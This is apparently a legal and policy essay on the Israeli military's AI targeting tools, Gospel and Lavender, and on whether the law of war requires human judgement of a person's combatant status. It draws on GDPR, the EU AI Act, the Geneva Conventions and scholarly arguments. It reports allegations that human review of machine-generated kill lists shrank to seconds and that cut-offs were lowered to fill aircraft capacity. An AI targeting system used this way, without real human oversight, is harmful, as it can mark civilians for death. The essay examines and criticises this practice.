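According to *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), the Gospel tool combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects that may have a link to an armed group. An analyst must then independently examine the basis for the suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target.

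The pace is less controversial, because officers have boasted about it. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said it had once produced 50 targets in Gaza a year, but produced 100 in a single day during the fighting of May 2021. *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) calculates this as a 72,900% increase, but notes that the figure compares rates of producing targets, not numbers of air strikes. The figure also treats one day's output as if it were a yearly average. Other official figures suggest the same trend, however. The IDF says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or more than 400 a day. An Israeli colonel told *The Jerusalem Post* that October that, with AI, the military could for the first time assemble new targets faster than it attacked them.

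When analysts needed months to find fifty targets, they presumably learned a good deal about each one along the way. A faster supply of targets removes the natural limit set by that slow work, but it does not prove that anyone checked the targets badly, since the IDF could have hired more analysts.

### Lavender

Lavender, which deals with people, became public in April 2024 through an investigation by Yuval Abraham for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call. Progressive Hub republished it as *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, which says the sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand involvement with AI for generating targets. Fortune (2024) reported their claims but warned that it could not verify them.

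| | The officers' account | The IDF's account |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender does | Scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for likely membership of an armed group | Organises and cross-references existing intelligence in a database |
| People marked | As many as 37,000 at one point | Gives no number; denies that it is a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack |
| Errors | About 10%, according to an internal check | Gives no rate; says that staff verify the data and that the tools reduce errors |
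| Review | About 20 seconds per person, mostly to confirm that the target was male | An analyst's independent examination, an intelligence officer's approval and a commander's decision |

The officers also described some of the earlier steps. According to Fortune, the training data included some Palestinian civil defence workers, whose job is to rescue people and put out fires. If this is right, somebody had labelled these civilians as militants, and the software learned to identify militants partly from those labels.

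The features are less certain. *How Israeli military's AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, by TRT World, a Turkish broadcaster very hostile to Israel, lists frequent changes of address, changes of phone and membership of a WhatsApp group that includes a militant. Human Rights Watch found similar methods in Israeli military publications but cautioned that Lavender's exact inputs were not fully accessible. Its *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four of the digital tools used in Gaza relied on "faulty data and inexact approximations".

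The investigation claims that staff checked a sample of Lavender's entries by hand during the first two weeks of the war. When about 90% of the sample proved correct, the army gave general approval to use the lists. From then on, according to the extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), nobody had to thoroughly examine why the machine had chosen a person or check the raw intelligence. One officer said he had added nothing as a human beyond a stamp of approval.

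Another tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted the army when a marked man entered his home. Two of the sources said that early in the war the army permitted attacks that it expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians along with one junior operative. If so, wrongly marking one man could lead to many deaths. The IDF denies having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and says that it weighs the expected harm separately for every strike.

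### What the error rate means

In the invented example, 90% was the share of members whom the software found, and 39% of its flags were still wrong. The 90% figure for Lavender seems instead to be the share of identifications that were correct, since the sources said that roughly one in ten was mistaken. At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would contain about 3,700 wrong entries. The figure does not measure how many members the software missed.

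A sample taken in the first two weeks also would not reveal the accuracy of later lists, because the error rate changes with the cut-off. In the interview *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (Woodcock and Rehak, 2026), Rehak, a computer scientist, claims that when aircraft were still available after the day's initial targets had been hit, the military lowered the cut-off until it had as many new targets as it wanted. If that happened, the number of available aircraft helped determine who counted as a fighter, and the people added last were probably the most likely to be misidentified. But he and Woodcock, a legal researcher, rely on journalists' anonymous sources for how the system was used. They also treat the technical plausibility of the accounts as support, but plausibility shows only that the military could have done this.

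Some of their other numbers are less convincing. Woodcock cites a figure of 850,000 potential targets detected in Gaza and Lebanon by the end of 2025, which she attributes to the arms company Elbit Systems. She takes such numbers to suggest that the IDF had targeted half or more of Gaza's population and infrastructure. This does not follow, because a detector can register the same truck many times, some of the detections were in Lebanon, and detecting an object does not mean targeting it.

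It is also unclear what the hand-checkers counted as correct. They could hardly have known each man's real function, so they presumably compared Lavender's result with what analysts would otherwise have concluded. If the analysts treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a fighter, identifying a cook employed by that wing as a fighter would count as correct. The IDF's published rules refer to "members of an organized armed group" and omit the ICRC's requirement of a continuous combat function.

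### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF's answer has been consistent since April 2024. In *IDF Response as Sent to the Guardian*, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one, and said Lavender was "not a system, but simply a database". In a longer statement, first published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF adds that analysts cannot rely solely on a person's presence in the database to identify him as a target. It also says that the officer who identifies a target is not the one who decides to strike it.

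The two accounts are partly compatible. The IDF mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers described what people did in the first weeks of a war. A soldier can break a directive or follow it in a way nobody intended. An analyst who glances at an entry and confirms that the target is male has, on paper, reviewed it. Elliott similarly suggests, in *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), that Lavender may have been designed to store intelligence about persons of interest, while some staff used it to validate targets.

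The two accounts contradict each other on whether software estimated how likely people were to be militants. Calling the result a database does not settle this, since a database can store such scores. Earlier Israeli statements make the denial harder to accept. In February 2023, a Colonel Yoav, who then led an AI centre in the military's signals intelligence unit, said that one system could find "dangerous people" when given a list of people already incriminated. This sounds a lot like learning from labelled examples, although Nadibaidze and colleagues think he was describing a tracking tool. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military credited Gospel with helping it to identify "enemy combatants" as well as equipment. But six months later, the IDF described Gospel as a tool for suggesting physical objects.

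None of this proves the officers' figures. The number of people marked, the 10% error rate and the twenty seconds all come from the same investigation. *The Guardian*'s parallel report drew on the same sources, according to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, so it is not independent confirmation.

### Later evidence

Some documentary evidence exists, though it does not concern Lavender. Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* describes data that the organisation found in May 2024 in the code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, where the military had published it, apparently by mistake. It seemed to include operational data from systems for monitoring people's movements and for projecting civilian harm from attacks in particular areas. This is stronger evidence than anonymous testimony because the military published it itself, but it contains no scores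 for individual people.

*The Washington Post* later reported, according to TRT World, that soldiers used facial recognition to match photographs of people in their homes with the Lavender database. Its sources also described software that estimated whether civilians had left an area by counting active phones. If fewer than 25% of the residents seemed to be present, bombing could go ahead. The count missed children without phones, people whose phones were switched off, and people in areas with a poor signal. In this account, nobody classified the uncounted children, and the estimate of civilians at risk left them out because the army had chosen to count phones.

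The largest new body of testimony is *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor that premiered in Venice in September 2026. Twenty-four Israeli military and intelligence insiders appear in it with their faces and voices altered, four times as many witnesses as in the 2024 investigation. The Times of Israel's *IDF rejects testimonies in Israeli-made documentary about AI-powered killing in Gaza* reports that they describe Lavender as identifying people from their phone calls, movements and interactions. But Abraham was also behind the 2024 investigation, and the film builds on his earlier reporting, as The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* explains, so some of the witnesses may be the original sources.

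The IDF rejected the film, saying that nobody could verify the witnesses' identities or whether they had served, and that "human personnel only" selected and approved strikes. The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film a "deliberate distortion of reality" and said that military lawyers were examining possible legal action, according to The Free Press Journal's *NAZA Documentary Backlash* (2026). The objection about anonymity is fair, but the threat of legal action gives other insiders a good reason to stay anonymous.

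The IDF could settle a good part of the dispute, without revealing any features or sources, by publishing how often its analysts looked someone up in Lavender and then declined to propose that person as a target. If about 10% of the entries were wrong, careful analysts should have rejected at least that share, and a rejection rate close to zero would mean that their review had caught almost none of the errors.

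## Rules that say who must decide

No treaty sets up a board or a hearing to decide whether a man on a target list is a fighter. If soldiers capture him instead of attacking him, other rules apply, and some name the body that must decide his status. European civilian law also limits decisions by software, and one rule specifies how many people must confirm a machine's result. None of these rules governs targeting, but their contrast with targeting law affects how lawyers read it.

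### Prisoners of war

Article 5 of the Third Geneva Convention of 1949 covers people who commit a belligerent act and fall into enemy hands. If there is doubt about whether they qualify as prisoners of war, they keep the Convention's protection until a "competent tribunal" has determined their status. The Convention leaves the make-up of the tribunal to the State. US Army regulations, for example, require three commissioned officers.

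An army would breach Article 5 if it denied a doubtful captive this protection because software, or a lieutenant acting alone, had classified him as a civilian. According to the ICRC's 1960 commentary on the Convention, an earlier draft would have let "some responsible authority" decide, and delegates objected that one person, possibly of low rank, should not make so grave a decision. A tribunal can presumably treat a software score as evidence, as it would an intelligence report, but its members still have to decide.

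Article 5 applies only when there is doubt about a captive's status, and it does not specify who decides whether there is doubt. In February 2002, President George W. Bush determined that captured Taliban fighters, as a group, did not qualify as prisoners of war, so in his government's view tribunals were unnecessary. Software could have the same effect if a captor treats a score of 97 out of 100 as removing all doubt and therefore convenes no tribunal. Additional Protocol I makes this harder for the States that have joined it, because Article 45 requires them to presume that a captured fighter who claims prisoner-of-war status has it.

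### Interned civilians

The Fourth Geneva Convention protects civilians in the hands of a State that is not their own. The State may *intern* them (hold them for security reasons without a criminal charge) only under certain conditions.

| Provision | Where it applies | When the State may intern | Who must look at the case again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles 42 and 43 | The State's own territory | Only if its security makes this "absolutely necessary" | A court or administrative board, as soon as possible and then at least twice a year |
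| Article 78 | Occupied territory | For "imperative reasons of security" | An appeal body, with the least possible delay, and then a competent body, if possible every six months |

Both provisions are more specific about the review of an internment order than about the initial decision. Article 42 states when a State may order internment but not who must give the order, and Article 78 requires only that the decision follow a "regular procedure" laid down by the occupying power. An initial order issued by software would not obviously contradict the Convention's wording on who decides. The State would breach Article 43, however, if no court or board then reconsidered the order, or if the board merely ran the same software again and copied the result.

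A State could also breach Article 42 before any review was due, by interning everyone who scores above a cut-off. Jelena Pejic, a former legal adviser at the ICRC, explains in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* that internment is the most severe measure of control IHL allows over civilians, and that the State must evaluate civilians' conduct case by case. A high score does not establish that the State must intern a particular woman rather than, for instance, order her to live in another town.

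Lewis and Sweeney set out the mental tasks that Article 42 arguably involves, together with the later reviews:

- defining what counts as a threat to the State's security
- determining who is a protected person under the provision
- gathering security-related information about protected persons in the area
- determining whether a person belongs to a group that aims to cause disturbances
- determining whether the person is engaged in espionage or sabotage
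- determining whether the person seriously endangers security in some other way
- deciding whether security makes it absolutely necessary to intern this person or assign her a residence
- reconsidering that decision at least twice a year.

Software could do much of the information-gathering, but defining a threat to the State is closer to policy. Determining who is a protected person can take more than comparing nationalities, although the Convention's definition depends mainly on nationality. In the *Delalić* case, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated Bosnian Serbs in a Bosnian government prison camp as protected persons, even though they and their captors were nationals of the same new State. A program that compared nationalities would have excluded these prisoners at the second task, and nobody would then have asked whether holding them was absolutely necessary.

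### Predictive algorithms in detention

There is no publicly confirmed case of an algorithm alone deciding to detain someone in an armed conflict, according to Pejic's post for the Lieber Institute. Lawyers have mostly debated tools that armed forces might adopt, modelled on those that some American courts use for bail and parole. This debate largely leaves out prisoners of war, because a State may hold them for their status alone until active hostilities end.

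Deeks (2019), in *Detaining by algorithm*, expects military officials to use algorithmic tools to guide their decisions but not to make them. She addresses the objection that an algorithm judges a detainee by what other people did. This objection matters more in war than it might elsewhere, because IHL allows security detention only on the basis of the person's own activities. Deeks replies that a tool that predicts better than people do may be worth using, and that it will sometimes recommend release. She adds that officials can still consider things the tool leaves out, such as remorse, and that judges who claim to look only at the person in front of them probably also draw on their experience of similar defendants.

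Her last reply fairly describes how judges think. But a judge normally has to give reasons, and a higher court can reject the reason "men like him are usually dangerous". If an official's reason is that the score was high, the higher court needs to know what produced the score.

The first reply depends on the tool being accurate, which Bridgeman (2019) doubts. A predictive model needs a lot of reliable data from conditions like those in which people will use it. In war, the data is scarce, and a change of alliances can make last year's signs of danger point to the wrong people. The builders also need to know whether earlier detentions were correct, which is hard to find out. Suppose an army holds 1,000 people and releases 400, of whom 20 later attack it. The army has learned something about those 400 people, but not what the other 600 would have done if released. It therefore cannot tell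 how many of the 600 it is holding needlessly, even with a model trained on its records.

Bridgeman concludes that deferring too much to an inaccurate model could violate a State's obligations, because the tests for internment are so strict. A more accurate model would weaken her objection, but it would do much less to answer McGregor (2019), who argues that leaving detention decisions entirely to algorithms would be incompatible with human rights law however well they performed. She argues that algorithms find correlations across groups, so they cannot make the individual decision that both human rights law and IHL require.

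This argument may also rule out human predictions, because any prediction about a person relies partly on how other people have behaved. A model can also take account of the detainee's own conduct. McGregor's argument is stronger when the inputs include the conduct of relatives or neighbours, since a board that detained a man because of his brother's record would be acting unlawfully whether or not it used a model.

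McGregor also holds that a human in the loop is not enough unless that person is effective, which depends partly on whether they can understand the algorithm. Officials have a reason to defer to a recommendation to detain, because they risk blame if they release someone who then carries out an attack. People have told McGregor that military decision-makers, being used to risk, would defer less than civilian judges. She would keep testing that claim.

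Deeks raises the possibility of attaching a default outcome to certain scores, so that the army would release anyone with a "low threat" score unless an official made a compelling case against release. This default is fairly easy to reconcile with Article 42, because it makes detention harder. The opposite default, under which someone with a high score stays interned until she disproves it, would be much harder to defend. The State has to show that interning her is necessary, and this default would shift that burden to her.

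### When a credit score is a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

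The word "solely" seems to let organisations avoid the rule by having one produce a score and another take the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice considered this arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

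The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was insufficient. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the affected person never invokes it. SCHUFA would therefore breach Article 22 by producing scores that lenders relied on this heavily, unless an exception applied.

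The judgment does not settle how strongly a lender must draw on a score to meet the test. As Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders used the scores, so it did not have to decide whether a bank that rejected 70% of applicants with low scores would meet it.

The GDPR does not cover national security activities, so it would not protect the man in the invented phone-record case, even in Europe. But the Court's reasoning fits his case well. His score would count as the decision if officers approved almost everyone above the cut-off, regardless of who the form listed as the decision-maker. There would also be a similar gap in explanations, because the engineers could claim that they had only supplied information, and the officer would not know what it was based on.

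The analogy is weaker when it comes to evidence. An officer might agree with the software nearly every time because he never checks it, or because he checks carefully and the software is nearly always right. A high approval rate therefore cannot by itself prove that the software made the decision.

Article 22 may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would make it weaker than a prohibition with limited exceptions. But in March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that governments appeared to have removed this change from a draft compromise text in the Council.

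### Two people to confirm a face

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a more explicit rule for remote biometric identification, which means using software to recognise people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. Under Article 14(5), nobody may act on such an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

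A police force would breach this rule if one officer confirmed a match and made an arrest alone, or if a second officer signed without looking, because the two must verify the match separately. It is less clear whether the force would comply if each officer looked at the match for one second. The Act's preamble suggests that recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough, although logs cannot prove that either officer thought about the face before pressing a button.

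The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law treats the requirement as disproportionate. This large exception covers the areas where a false match could most easily deprive someone of her liberty.

The rule also does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 in their *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This amendment did not change the wording of Article 14 and, according to the National Law Review, entered into force on 27 July. Systems already in use by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

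As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it largely does not apply to armies. If a police force uses the same face-recognition software as an army for ordinary policing, the Act covers that use.

Even if Article 14(5) applied to armies, it would answer only part of the question about status, because it concerns a person's identity, not his conduct. Afghanistan is an extreme example. According to the Lieber Institute post, coalition forces collected fingerprints, iris scans and facial photographs from almost nine million Afghans and used them to check detainees against lists of suspects. After the Taliban took over in 2021, its fighters reportedly used these systems to find former members of the security forces. The coalition and the Taliban could both correctly identify the same man from a scan, yet the coalition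 would treat him as an ally and the Taliban would treat him as an enemy.

### The argument from silence

The rules on attacks are much less specific. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I assigns the main precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It does not require a tribunal or expressly require that a human being decide.

A State that wanted to automate its target lists could argue that treaty drafters name a decision-maker when they want one. Article 45 of Additional Protocol I requires a competent tribunal to decide the status of a captive when it is in doubt, but the Protocol requires nothing similar for a target. EU lawmakers likewise wrote "natural persons" when they wanted to specify humans. The State could add that, under a traditional principle of international law, States may do whatever no rule forbids, so they may also choose who or what decides a target's status.

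The usual reply is that the drafters of 1949 and 1977 could assume that a human would decide. When the delegates debated Article 5, they were choosing between one officer and several. The contrast between Articles 45 and 57 is therefore good evidence that an army need not convene a tribunal before an attack, since soldiers cannot hold a hearing during an ambush. But it is poor evidence that an army may leave humans out of the decision, because nobody had proposed that option to the drafters. Lewis and Sweeney add that Article 57 appears to place the duty of proportionality on particular natural persons, namely those who plan or decide on an attack. This gives the reply some support, but the word "those" is a weak basis for a ban on decisions made without humans.

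The drafters knew about machines that kill without a human choosing the victim, since States had adopted a treaty on automatic submarine contact mines as early as 1907. A mine explodes when a ship touches it, without determining anyone's status, and the people who laid it remain responsible for having judged which ships would pass. The example suggests that States could accept weapons that act on a general judgement made in advance, but not that they considered software that classifies people.

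The European rules also give the State less help than it might seem. EU lawmakers wrote the AI Act with automated decisions in mind, so its omissions are more informative than those of the 1977 drafters. But according to the Act's preamble, they excluded armies partly because public international law is the more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force, not because they thought armies should be free to automate. A State that relied on this exclusion would therefore have to return to the treaties whose meaning is in dispute.

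So the argument from silence does not establish a freedom to automate. Nor does the reply that the drafters assumed human judgement establish a prohibition, because drafters assume many things they do not require. In 1949, they presumably expected armies to keep prisoner records on paper, but nobody thinks the Geneva Conventions forbid a database. Anyone who claims that human judgement is different has to show that the rules on attack require something only a person can do.

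## Whether the law of war reserves status judgements to human beings

Lewis and Sweeney made the most developed case for such a requirement in 2025. Its two premises are that only natural persons can administer the performance of a State's IHL obligations, and that in doing so they must exercise *cognitive agency*, a conscientious and intentional operation of mind. They present both premises as existing law rather than as a proposal, though they qualify nearly every step with "arguably".

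### Only people can act for a State

A State has no body or mind, so it can meet its obligations only through someone who acts for it. The Permanent Court of International Justice wrote in 1923 that States can act "only by and through their agents and representatives". The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the standard rules on State responsibility, added that an act of the State must involve an action or omission by a human being or a group.

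Lewis and Sweeney build on both statements. This framework took shape when States could act only through people, so international law never developed a notion of legal capacity for machines. A State authorises officers and ministers to act on its behalf, but Lewis and Sweeney know of no rule in the law of armed conflict that lets it authorise software to do so. They conclude that a State cannot perform an IHL obligation by relying solely on software. If no human conduct lay behind what a system did, there might also be nothing to attribute to the State.

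Article 57's reference to "those who plan or decide upon an attack" slightly supports this premise. Lewis and Sweeney also collect many government statements consistent with it. The US Department of Defense manual states that "it is persons who must comply with the law of war". Switzerland argued in 2016 that the drafters of the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols had States and individual humans in mind as the agents who would carry out these treaties. In 2024, ten States including Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States wrote that IHL imposes obligations on States, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines". Brazil went furthest, telling a 2019 meeting that IHL applies to autonomous weapons only as long as there is someone to hold accountable.

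Most of these statements concern who is responsible for an attack, not who judged the target. Russia, for example, told other States in 2024 that responsibility for an autonomous weapon rests with the official who assigns its mission and orders its use. On that view, a colonel who ordered a drone to attack anyone in a valley who matched a certain profile would be responsible, even though she had formed no view about any of the people it killed. A government could agree with every statement in the previous paragraph and still let software classify everyone on its target lists. The statements are good evidence that a machine cannot bear a State's obligations, but weak evidence that a person has to assess each target.

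### What cognitive agency requires

The second premise is meant to introduce a requirement of human thought. Lewis and Sweeney define cognitive agency as a mental operation by which one or more people, authorised by the State to act for it, see to the mental tasks that an obligation demands. The operation is *conscientious* if they are aware of the obligation, and *intentional* if they mean, in good faith, to perform it. They must also ensure that each task is done to a sufficient standard.

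On this definition, careful thought is therefore not enough. A civilian deciding whether to flee a city weighs many dangers, but she is not performing any State's obligation. An intelligence officer who spent a day studying a man's movements, but considered only whether a missile would hit him, would not have exercised cognitive agency in relation to the rule of distinction, because the officer never had the rule in mind. Someone who merely approves a machine's output without scrutiny would arguably not have exercised it either. Lewis and Sweeney distinguish cognitive agency from the guilty mind that criminal law requires, so a State could breach an obligation because this agency was missing even if no individual had committed a crime.

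Their support for the second premise is weaker than for the first. It relies partly on the assertion that every IHL obligation requires someone to carry out such an operation of mind, which is close to the point in dispute. The assertion is plausible for proportionality, since the rule depends on what an attacker should expect and on whether the expected harm is excessive. In the *Galić* case, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected. That test is hard to apply without a person whose circumstances a court can examine.

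The assertion is less plausible for simple prohibitions. A pilot who has never heard of the rule against attacking civilians might bomb a column of enemy tanks in an empty desert. He would not intend to comply with the rule, yet it would be strange to say that his State had broken it, because he attacked no civilians. Lewis and Sweeney could reply that the State broke some other duty, such as the duty to instruct its soldiers. But then the need for thought comes from particular duties, not from a general condition on all of them, and anyone who claims that the law requires human thought about a person's status has to say which duty requires it. The duty to verify targets is the most likely candidate.

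### Administering an obligation and carrying out a task

One objection is that software may come to perform some of these mental tasks better than people do. Lewis and Sweeney answer by distinguishing between administering an obligation and executing a task within it. A ship's captain may rely on an instrument that measures the depth of the water far better than she could, but she is still the one who has to keep the ship off the rocks. Similarly, software might estimate how many civilians are in a street while a commander remains in charge of the State's compliance with the rule on proportionality.

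They list eight tasks for that rule. The people concerned have to:

- gather information about civilians in the area
- gather information about civilian objects
- gather information about the military advantage and assess it
- consider whether the information is good enough in the circumstances
- estimate the expected harm to civilians
- judge what amount of harm would be excessive
- compare the harm with the advantage in light of that judgement
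- refrain from an attack that may be excessive.

The paper's list of targeting tasks includes deciding who is a civilian only implicitly. The first task is to collect information about the civilians in an area, which requires some way of telling who they are. The corresponding list for interning civilians explicitly includes determining who is a protected person. The paper therefore says less about status in targeting, where a mistake can kill, than in detention.

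Lewis and Sweeney also do not say which tasks a machine may execute. Their definition allows for execution by AI "if permissible", and they leave States to take positions on what is permissible. They expect States to differ. Some might reserve every task to people, some allow extensive reliance on AI subject to conditions, and others reserve only certain tasks, such as those that need a value judgement. Lewis and Sweeney accept that commanders might in some circumstances be obliged to use AI, and they regard well-validated tools for locating civilians as a plausible case for relying on it.

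This leaves a large gap on the status of individuals. Suppose a careful general runs the invented army's programme for scoring residents by their phone records. She and her lawyers adopt the ICRC's definition of membership in an armed group, test the software against independent evidence, choose the cut-off themselves and restrict the software's use to the region where they tested it. The software then classifies the residents, and nobody looks at any of them individually. The general knew of the State's obligation, meant to perform it and took steps to ensure that the classification met a certain standard. If a machine is allowed to do the classifying, she may well have exercised cognitive agency.

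Therefore, even if both premises are true, the man in the phone-record case could still die without anyone having considered him. The premises do rule out a system that engineers build without any authorised person considering the legal test.

A State that reserved value judgements to people would have to do somewhat more. Lewis and Sweeney treat moral judgement as part of cognitive agency, so judging what is excessive is part of the mental work that the law requires. Choosing how much certainty an army needs before it kills is presumably part of that work too, but a general can make that choice once and apply it to half a million people.

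### The earlier and stricter version

Lewis had set out a more demanding scheme in his 2022 chapter. It lists eight preconditions for a State to respect international law when it uses AI in an armed conflict, and all eight concern what people must do:

1. People exercise and implement the law on the State's behalf.
2. They sufficiently understand how the technology performs and what effects it has in the particular circumstances.
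3. They work out which law applies.
4. They assess beforehand whether the planned use would be lawful.
5. They impose the limits that the law requires, before and during the use.
6. They assess afterwards whether the use was lawful.
7. They assess whether the State is responsible for any violation.
8. They help to bring that responsibility about, for instance by arranging reparation.

The second precondition would exclude many arrangements that the 2025 paper might allow. It requires human agents to understand the whole socio-technical system, including how its parts depend on each other. In the phone-record case, the officer did not know what the score measured, and the engineers did not know how quickly officers approved the names. However, the chapter refers to human agents in the plural and does not settle whether one of them must understand the whole system or each only a part. If partial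 understanding is enough, an army could meet the precondition without anyone knowing how the system as a whole labels someone a "fighter".

The fifth precondition concerns systems already in use. Lewis writes that people may have to set new limits if circumstances materially change. In the invented region, an army that approved the software in a quiet year would have to reconsider once bombing displaced the residents.

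The two texts also differ. In 2022, Lewis described an approach under which States may not place the primary exercise of the law in machines, either partly or wholly. The later distinction between administering and executing allows machines to do part of the work. Whether this is a retreat depends on what classifying a person involves. The 2022 chapter reserves classification to people if it is an application of the law, but a machine may be able to do it if it is only a task that feeds into such an application. Classification seems closer to an application of the law, because it means deciding whether facts satisfy a legal test, but this is not stated in either text.

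### What the argument concedes

Lewis and Sweeney acknowledge that cognitive agency is not a recognised term in international law, and that legal doctrine does not expressly make it a condition for performing IHL obligations. The English word "agency" may also lack an exact equivalent in many other languages. Their research assistant offered three Russian translations, one of which means roughly "capacity for decision-making". They nevertheless maintain that the new term describes a long-standing assumption.

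Lewis and Sweeney also looked for contrary evidence. They found no State that had expressly claimed that artificial agents can administer its IHL obligations, and no legal proceeding that had treated an AI system as a legal person. Courts and legislatures have given special legal status to companies, rivers and, in a 2022 Argentine case, a puma, but Lewis and Sweeney regard these as unique exceptions. They accept that the absence of contrary claims does not prove that States agree with them. Even without such proof, they argue, the existing position holds until States deliberately change it.

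This silence is weak evidence, because no government needs to make the contrary claim. A State that wants software to do most of its targeting will say that its officers made every decision with the help of a useful tool, as the Israeli military more or less says about its own systems. It does not have to claim that the software has legal capacity. The real disagreement is over how much those officers have to do, and States have been much vaguer about that.

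The fallback also assumes that there is an existing position to preserve. A State could answer that there is only a habit, which international law leaves it free to change. The dispute would then return to the argument from silence, which supports neither side.

### The ICRC's position

The ICRC addresses judgement more directly than most governments do. In a 2019 paper quoted by Lewis and Sweeney, it argued that combatants have a "unique obligation to make the judgements required of them" by the rules on hostilities, and that they cannot transfer this responsibility to "a machine, a piece of software or an algorithm". Including software extends the position from weapons to decision support. An analyst who lets a program decide that a man is a fighter has transferred a judgement, even if a human pilot later drops the bomb. Governments take the ICRC's views seriously but are not bound by them.

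In a working paper for the UN talks of August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that are designed or used to target humans directly. It would restrict other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military objectives *by nature*. A tank is a military objective by nature, whereas a school becomes one only if soldiers use it for a military purpose.

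With these two rules in place, autonomous weapons would avoid nearly all the difficult judgements about status. A machine that may attack only tanks does not have to distinguish a farmer with a rifle from a fighter, or notice that a building is being used as a school again. It would still have to recognise a tank whose crew is trying to surrender. But the bans would not apply to a program that adds the farmer to a target list and leaves the attack to a pilot.

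### The argument from human dignity

Some writers think that a machine should not decide who dies even if it never makes a mistake. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council that if killing by machine is inherently wrong, no amount of technical competence can justify it. The philosopher Peter Asaro argued in 2012 that a killing is arbitrary unless a human being has made an informed decision that it is justified. In his view, a machine that sorts people by their features cannot make such a decision because it does not grasp what a human life is worth.

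The dignity argument is an argument about existing law only if a legal rule supports it. Its supporters usually cite the *Martens clause*, which dates from 1899 and now appears in Additional Protocol I. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves people under the protection of custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can prohibit anything by itself or only helps them interpret other rules. If it only helps with interpretation, dignity is a reason to read the rules on attack as requiring human judgement, but it does not create a separate requirement.

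The usual objection to the dignity argument is that war is undignified however people wage it. An artillery crew that shells a regiment ten miles away does not consider the worth of each soldier in it, and IHL permits the shelling. Soldiers are lawful targets because of the group they belong to, so it is hard to argue that the law owes each of them individual consideration. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who is critical of autonomous weapons, has cautioned other critics against relying on dignity alone, partly because people mean different things by it.

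This objection works for uniformed soldiers but is weaker for people whose status is in doubt. Nobody has to consider a soldier's conduct to know that he may be attacked. On the ICRC's view, a civilian or a member of an armed group becomes a target only through what he himself does. A score that puts a man on a list because he resembles other men leaves out his own conduct, which is what is supposed to make him a target. This also breaks the legal test, so one can object to it without any theory of dignity. But the dignity argument explains why a good match rate might not satisfy everyone. The man has a complaint if nobody considered what he did, even if most of the others on the list were fighters.

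A defender of the software can still argue that the person being classified may reasonably prefer a machine's classification to careful human consideration if the human process is more likely to lead to his wrongful death.

### The case for judging by results

That reply is central to the opposing view, which holds that IHL exists to limit the harm war does and regulates what armies do to people, not what officers think. No article of Additional Protocol I states that a human being must judge a target's status. If a machine can tell fighters from civilians better than soldiers can, its proponents argue, an unwritten duty of human judgement would get civilians killed.

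Requiring human assessment can be uncomfortable when a program makes fewer mistakes. Suppose an army attacks 1,000 people in a year, and human analysts wrongly identify 15% of them as fighters while a tested program wrongly identifies 8%. Insisting on the analysts would result in 70 more deaths.

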